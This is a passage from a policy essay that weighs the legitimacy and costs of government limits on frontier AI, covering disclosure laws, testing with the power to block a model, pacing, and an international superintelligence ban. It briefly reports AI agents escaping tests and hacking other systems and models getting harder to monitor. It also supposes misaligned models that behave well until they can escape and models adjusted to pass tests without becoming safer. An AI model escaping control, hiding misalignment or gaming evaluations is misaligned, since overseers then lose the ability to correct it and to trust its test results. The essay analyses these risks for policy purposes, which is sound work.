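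The woman still lost her case. The judges wouldn't make the government disprove every warning, because human knowledge is limited and everyone in a technological society has to live with some uncertainty. Even the few scientists who supported her argued only that nobody had refuted their theories. Most physicists thought the theories had been refuted, partly because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere throughout the Earth's history. The court therefore left the assessment to the government, which had examined the evidence. SBS reported that the court also found she could not give a coherent account of how the disaster would happen.

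The risk from AI would be harder to dismiss under the German rule. Superintelligence has never arisen in nature, so there is no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence. Many researchers and the heads of companies that build the models have given warnings, so the concern is not isolated. A German government that ignored these warnings might be failing in its duty to protect life. But the court also gave governments wide discretion, and would find a breach only if they had done nothing or their measures were plainly inadequate. The ruling supports the legitimacy of limits, but it does not show that any government has to impose a ban.

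### The pause on dangerous virus research

In October 2014, the US government acted on a disputed catastrophic risk by stopping new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Three years earlier, two laboratories had created bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, had shown that mistakes happen even at the best facilities.

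Experts disagreed far more about this risk than experts do about the risk from AI. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, calculated in 2015 that his own work would cause a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years. The government didn't wait for them to agree. It used the pause to commission a study of the risks and benefits and to ask an advisory board for new rules.

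The pause initially halted 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and started using a panel to review the most dangerous proposals. The panel had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. In May 2025 President Trump, who now calls the danger from AI a hoax, again suspended funding for this kind of dangerous research until officials had written a stricter policy.

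The pause on government funding for virus research is a useful precedent for acting before experts agree, but it involved very little coercion. The government stopped spending its own money, and a private laboratory could legally have continued. AI companies mostly use private money, so a similar pause on AI would require a legal prohibition, which needs more justification. The virus pause was also easier to defend because everyone could see that laboratories had accidents. The July attack on Hugging Face similarly makes a pause on AI easier to defend, since people can accept that AI systems sometimes escape their developers' control without accepting any estimate of the risk of extinction.

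### Capture, emergencies and power

Some critics suspect that limits would serve the companies that ask for them. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks had called Amodei's latest proposals "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford tests and auditors that would ruin a start-up.

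A company can benefit from a rule that is also good for everyone else, so whom a rule burdens is a better sign of regulatory capture than who benefits. A rule that applies only to the largest training runs burdens Anthropic and its main rivals, while a license for every AI developer would protect them from new competitors. The risk of capture is also a reason not to let the industry regulate itself, since it would then control the rules from the start. If a government's real reason for a limit were to protect the profits of a few companies, the limit would fail the test of public justification even if officials cited the risk of extinction.

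In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) objects to haste. He thinks existing laws, with some changes, can handle the threats from AI, and that comprehensive new regulation would wrongly treat AI as one technology when it is a tool with different uses in medicine, defense and commerce. He presents Trump and Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as agreeing with him. But in the post Lind quotes, Khan wrote that the government "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws".

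Existing law handles many harms from AI well. For example, a hospital regulator can already reject an unsafe diagnostic tool. The law works less well for extinction, because prosecutors usually act after someone has been hurt. Regulating AI by use also leaves a gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not yet used in any industry, so it isn't clear which specialist regulator would have been responsible for them.

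The comparison with Covid raises a broader worry about emergency powers. In 2020 governments closed schools and confined people to their homes based on uncertain forecasts, and some restrictions stayed in place after the evidence stopped supporting them. A government that can invoke human extinction has an even better excuse, because almost any measure looks mild compared with extinction. But a limit on frontier models would directly restrict a handful of companies, not the daily lives of hundreds of millions of people. Legislators also have time to debate it, so they don't need to rely on a leader's emergency powers. The worry is much stronger for a global ban that required permanent surveillance of everyone with powerful computers.

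A few philosophers have argued from the importance of survival to conclusions that most people would reject. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons use Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it. They think these people would care a great deal about existential risk. Since nobody knows whether democracy best reduces that risk, these people would have reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. Few supporters of limits on AI want anything like this, but the argument shows why survival can't be the only test of legitimacy, and why a limit should come from elected legislators and remain open to challenge in court.

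Leaving AI unregulated can also concentrate power. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why society is giving private companies so much power to shape the human future. Citizens can vote out a government that misuses its limits on AI, a check they don't have on the head of an AI company. This is a reason to prefer public decisions about the risk, as long as the government doesn't also end up owning or commanding the most powerful models.

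### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) finds this pattern in all five surveys it compares. It includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

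These questions measure people's feelings about AI better than their support for a law. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still distrust the government to slow it down. The 73 percent combines people who are very worried with people who are only somewhat worried, and it doesn't show how likely any of them think extinction is. Neither question included the possible downsides of a slowdown.

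*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked more directly about policy. Respondents chose between accelerating AI progress, maintaining its current rate, slowing it down and pausing it indefinitely. A separate question asked whether companies, national governments or international bodies should manage most of the risks. Even these questions left out the costs. A poll would be more useful to legislators if it asked, for example, whether people would accept a two-month delay in new models if it cost each of them $1,600 over ten years.

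Popular support doesn't make a law legitimate. A ban on an unpopular religion would be illegitimate even if a majority voted for it, and a tax can be legitimate although most people dislike it. American polls also reveal little about opinion in the rest of the world, which would share the danger from AI and lose some of its benefits if the United States limited it. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. An American majority can authorize limits on American companies, but it can't consent to a risk or give up a cure on behalf of people in Brazil or Indonesia.

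Public opinion still matters when a government has several defensible options. If reasonable people could accept either a short test or no test, a democracy should let its citizens choose. The polls suggest that most Americans would want some restraint. Strong public support would also help a limit survive a change of government, which matters if researchers need several years to make AI safer.

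## Which limits the argument supports

A government's right to prevent extinction doesn't justify every law meant to prevent it. Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union apply a proportionality test to laws that restrict people's rights. They ask whether the restriction serves its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the burden is proportionate to the benefit. For limits on AI, the break-even test gives a rough answer to the last question. A limit that costs each person $10,000 has to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.1 percentage points to break even.

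A strict limit should be judged only by the risk it removes beyond what a milder one would. Suppose the risk is 1 percent and compulsory tests would remove 0.6 percentage points of it. A ban could then remove at most another 0.4 points. If AI would raise growth to 3 percent, a ten-year ban would cost $54,000 per person and would have to remove 0.54 points to justify that cost, so it would not be justified. If the tests were not an option, the ban could be justified, because it could remove up to the full 1 point.

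### Disclosure, incident reports and audits

The mildest limits let companies build what they like but make them disclose the risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and control catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though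 the audits don't begin until 2028.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators "without undue delay". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that this duty depends on one definition and that its scope is uncertain. American lawmakers face the same difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later nobody had settled which incidents count as "critical".

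None of these duties stops anyone from building a dangerous model. They lower the risk of extinction only if someone acts on the information, for example a legislator who sees incidents getting worse, or a company that fixes a problem to avoid the embarrassment of reporting it. A reporting deadline also doesn't help with incidents the company hasn't noticed, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police that Anthropic discovered two months later. The penalties are weak too. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, New York's $1 million is 0.002 percent of that revenue, while the European maximum of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion.

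Amodei's November essay proposes stronger versions of these rules. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and give outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to their safety practices. These requirements matter because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, before any release. An evaluator inside the company could have seen the test being set up, which was not possible from reading its published framework.

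He also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm their carelessness causes. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks even Anthropic's best safety practices are woefully inadequate.

Disclosure easily passes the proportionality test. If it costs as much as the compulsory tests priced earlier, about $7 per person over ten years, then lowering the risk of extinction by less than one in a million would be enough to justify it. The only milder option is voluntary disclosure. Amodei objects that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, and the least careful company is the least likely to volunteer.

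### Power to block a dangerous model

Inspections need to be backed by the authority to stop a dangerous model. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes a proposed federal framework that lacks this authority. The framework would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, before release, but CAISI could not block a release. Developers could also go ahead if CAISI failed to finish testing in time, so understaffing would weaken the requirement.

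The European Commission already has more power, because since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their access to the European market, as The Next Web (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can't stop tests in which a dangerous model might first escape, even though it can keep that model off the market.

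On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require evaluators to have a license, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

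The requirement of imminence suits extinction poorly. A government can show that a flood is imminent because the river is rising, but a misaligned model might behave well until it can escape, when it would be too late for a hearing. In the scenario Gan models in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three of 18 months, so a government that waited for clear signs would have very little time to act. The requirement does protect companies from officials who want to punish them for other reasons. Most of that protection would remain if a government could block a model for a few weeks on weaker evidence but then had to convince a court.

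Amodei's November principles go further than the leaked draft. Stanton quotes him as saying the government should be able to block releases, as well as training and internal company use, if they pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". He wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

A power to block models lowers the risk only if tests detect the danger and the developer then fixes it. If tests detect half of all dangerous models and the government blocks those, the risk falls by half at most. It falls by less if developers adjust models to pass the tests without making them safer. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models are getting harder to monitor, so the tests will probably need constant improvement.

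The economic cost of blocking a model depends mainly on how long it delays growth, and blocking one company's model leaves its competitors free to release theirs. Even a two-month delay to all of AI's extra growth would be justified in the 3 percent case if it reduced the risk by only 0.016 percentage points. A power to block also passes the test of necessity, because disclosure can't replace it when the company still makes the final decision.

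Congress has not passed such a law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a bill would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

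### Slowing the frontier

Pacing restrains companies even when nobody has shown that a particular model is dangerous. Amodei's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. He proposes a wait before companies may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has promised only 14 days for its own models (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

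Häggström, who also criticized Bostrom's argument for hurrying, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85, when the driver needs to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Anthropic's 14-day waits would then add up to 12 weeks, which is very little, while the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models, but the law would still be a much more serious limit than Anthropic's promise.

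*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company employees, calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but doesn't say how much to slow down. The letter has more than 1,300 signatories, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP recommends that the United States and China use their dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Such preparation costs little and doesn't restrict anyone.

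The most detailed proposals for a slowdown come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers four options:

1. A temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable.
3. A rule that companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
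4. A cap on the risk of catastrophe from each company, such as 1 percent a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

A pause is the simplest limit to enforce, but the project proposes it only as a stopgap. Minimum shares for safety research are harder to enforce because much research makes models both safer and more capable, so a company could call almost anything safety research. The project would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety share to get ahead would then also help its competitors.

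The cap is the project's preferred limit in principle, because it slows companies only when they are doing something dangerous and rewards them for choosing safer methods. It is also the easiest to abuse. Nobody can prove that an assessor's estimate is wrong, so companies would press for low estimates, and a government could use high ones against a company it disliked.

A cap of 1 percent takeover risk per company per month is extremely loose. The AI Futures Project compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The cap is also loose by the break-even test. With 10 percent growth, a month's delay costs about $9,000 per person, which is worth paying if it removes at least 0.09 points of extinction risk. Three companies at the cap would together add about 3 points of takeover risk every month. The project accepts such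 a high cap because it doubts that companies could reduce the risk much further while staying ahead of China. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

Its staff disagree about whether to slow AI development sharply now. They all want to do so once AI can fully automate coding, and their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, they all support testing milder rules.

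### What a cap and a deadline can promise

In Gan's model, the government caps the monthly hazard at about 1.6 percent for each of three companies and sets a deadline so that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late. Whether it can meet both limits depends on how productive safety research is, which is unknown. A government would need to know this before it promised to keep AI safe without falling behind.

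Call that productivity a, and let a = 1 be the scenario's best guess. If researchers use all the computing power for safety, each month multiplies the remaining hazard by e^(−0.236a). Cutting the final model's hazard to one fifty-seventh, as the cap requires, therefore takes at least

ln 57 ÷ (0.236 × a) ≈ 17.2 ÷ a months

Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. Companies can keep both promises only if 17.2 ÷ a is at most 30, so a must be at least 0.57. If a is at least 0.69, they can keep both by spending a year on safety research and then following their original path of development. At 0.69, this policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of five years' value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any policy would keep both promises.

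These results rest on one group's judgments. The AI Futures Project offered the figures of 18 months and 75 percent "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. It also guessed that a well-run cap would lower the risk to around 40 percent. Gan estimated the productivity of safety research from that guess by assuming that a one-year pause would have the same effect. A more pessimistic guess would have lowered the estimate and might have left no workable policy.

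Also, the catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of control, which people might survive. If a quarter of AI takeovers led to extinction, as Greenblatt guessed, the 75 and 8 percent risks of catastrophe would correspond to extinction risks of about 19 and 2 percent. The cap also allows more risk than it seems to, since companies that stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The safer policy has a lower risk because its hazard is far below the cap most of the time.

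A cap holds the danger at a set level, so the delay depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's simulated cap would delay some stage of development by 25 months if that research were half as productive as the best guess, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. Rules about computing power set the length of the delay instead, so the danger depends on the research. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares like the AI Futures Project's would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule that companies use only old models in their research would raise it by 16.8 points. In both cases people would live with dangerous models for longer without getting better at controlling them.

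So pacing could fail even the requirement that a limit serve its aim. Gan compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares lowered the risk in every case, by 15 to 71 points, while the effect of the rule about old models ranged from raising it by 12 points to lowering it by 36. Amodei's waiting period resembles the rule about old models, but Gan's rule makes companies use models that are 21 months old, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would do less harm or good. A law that imposed the wait would be more likely to help if it also made companies spend more on safety research.

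### An international ban on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes in detail how a ban could work. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at MIRI, the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress toward superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

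The draft forbids any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for those above 10²² operations. To enforce these limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and move any group of more than 16 H100s into a monitored data center. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and fairly small companies. The coalition would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the ban harder to verify, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to detect such research.

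This limit covers much more than superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which nobody considers superintelligent, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed. Estimates of that reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at threefold, after three years a training run at the limit could achieve what now takes 27 times as much computing power. A limit on computing power alone would soon stop working, which is why the draft also restricts what scientists may study. That restriction makes the draft much harder to justify to people who doubt the danger.

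The argument for the ban is that nothing milder would work. Scher and colleagues think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence, so a license to build one would offer no protection. They call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. But a 10 percent risk would also justify tests and pacing, and the ban is necessary only if those would leave too much of the risk in place. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible, so the disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is.

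Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. In the 3 percent growth case, losing all of AI's extra growth would cost $54,000 per person over the first ten years, and the ban would have to reduce extinction risk by 0.54 percentage points to justify that loss. If existing models could supply 60 percent of the extra growth, the cost would fall to about $22,000 and the required reduction to 0.22 points. If AI would also have prevented a tenth of all deaths throughout the decade, the ban would have to reduce the risk by about another 0.8 points.

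Enforcement could be dangerous as well. The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, but the draft also allows it to disrupt projects to build superintelligence. That could lead to a war between nuclear powers, the sort of disaster the ban is meant to prevent.

No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for one did not exist. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They therefore propose reaching the full ban in stages, which would also let governments stop at a milder limit if it turned out to be enough.

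### Resilience and the option to restrain AI later

Some critics would rather prepare society for dangerous AI than restrict its development. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They don't assume that automating AI research will lead to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions, and they call resilience (a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

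Resilience does well on the proportionality test because it restricts almost nobody and helps even if the extinction risk is zero. Faster vaccine production protects people from natural diseases as well as engineered ones, and better computer security protects them from human criminals as well as AI agents. Resilience could also lower the risk of extinction by making it harder for a hostile AI to kill everyone. But it doesn't make a misaligned system less likely, and recovery is impossible after extinction. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could defeat any defense will therefore want limits as well as resilience.

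A related idea is to prepare for restrictions without imposing them yet. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Winter and Bullock think some policies can reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation.

The main objection to waiting is that governments may lose the power to act. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), published before Kapoor and colleagues' essay, lists ways this could happen. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, which governments can find, but running the finished model takes only a few. The files of a leading open model fit into about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's drive, and no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Preventing the training of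 a dangerous model is therefore far easier than containing one that already exists.

Other, slower changes would also make restraint harder. Chips are spreading to more countries, some of them smuggled. Researchers are learning to train models across many small data centers, which inspectors would struggle to find. People may come to depend on AI for their jobs and companionship, and AI companies may become rich enough to block new laws. Barnett thinks nobody can say in advance when it will be too late, and recommends acting early.

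The steps he recommends are much milder than a ban. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing in a few places, develop ways to monitor how the chips are used, require companies to report what their models can do, and talk to rival countries. If this cost the United States $1 billion a year, each American would pay about $29 over ten years. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that people will die out unless governments can restrain AI later. The steps are then worthwhile if they raise the chance of successful restraint by 0.03 percentage points.

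That is a strong case for most of the proposed measures, though some conflict with resilience. Barnett would limit small buyers' purchases of chips and have them rent computing power from a few large companies. This would make chips easier to track, but it would also make everyone more dependent on those companies, so a single failure or break-in could do more damage. Tracking chips, reporting and diplomacy don't have this drawback, so someone who favors resilience can support them while opposing a ban.

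### Who should support which limits

The table shows how much of the extinction risk each limit must remove to be worth its cost, for someone who puts that risk at 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. The figures use the earlier costs and a value of $10 million per life, and they leave out medical benefits.

| Limit | Growth with AI | Cost per person | Share to remove if the risk is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
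|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits | Any | $7 | 0.07% | 0.007% | 0.0007% |
| Tests and power to block, with a two-month delay | 3% | $1,600 | 16% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Tests and power to block, with a two-month delay | 10% | $18,000 | Cannot pass | 18% | 1.8% |
| Pacing that delays AI by a year | 3% | $9,700 | 97% | 9.7% | 1% |
| Pacing that delays AI by a year | 10% | $108,000 | Cannot pass | Cannot pass | 11% |
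| Ban, first ten years | 3% | $54,000 | Cannot pass | 54% | 5.4% |
| Ban, first ten years | 10% | $541,000 | Cannot pass | Cannot pass | 54% |

At an extinction risk of 0.1 percent, the argument clearly supports disclosure and tests that run alongside development, but it does not support a ban. With 3 percent growth, a two-month delay for testing is worthwhile only if the tests remove about a sixth of the risk, which is possible but hard to demonstrate. A year's delay would have to remove almost all of the risk, and even then it would not be worthwhile if it caused any medical loss.

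If the risk of extinction is 1 percent, tests and a power to block pass even if they are only moderately effective. Pacing is less certain to pass. With 3 percent growth, a year's delay has to remove about a tenth of the risk. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research followed by the original path of development removes well over nine-tenths of the total hazard. If safety research achieves nothing, a slowdown may remove none of the risk or even add to it. The choice therefore depends much more on what researchers achieve in that year than on whether the risk is 1 percent or 2 percent. With 10 percent growth, a year's delay can't pass on the table's figures. But after an adjustment for diminishing marginal utility, it has to remove about 64 percent of the risk, so it could pass if safety research is very productive.

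At a 10 percent risk of extinction, pacing passes if it removes a ninth of the risk, even with very fast growth, but it is uncertain whether the ban passes. With 3 percent growth, the ban has to remove only about a twentieth of the risk. But people who put the risk at 10 percent usually expect extremely capable AI, which 10 percent growth would also require, so the last row of the table applies to most of them. In that row, the ban has to remove 54 percent of the risk, or about 35 percent after adjusting for diminishing marginal utility.

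An effective global ban could remove that much of the risk, but a ban that China ignored or a secret project evaded might not. The ban also has to remove that much risk beyond what tests and pacing would remove at a far lower cost. If pacing would cut a 10 percent risk to 2 percent, a ban could remove at most 2 more percentage points, far less than the fast-growth case requires. If pacing would do almost nothing because alignment needs decades of work, the case for a ban is much stronger.
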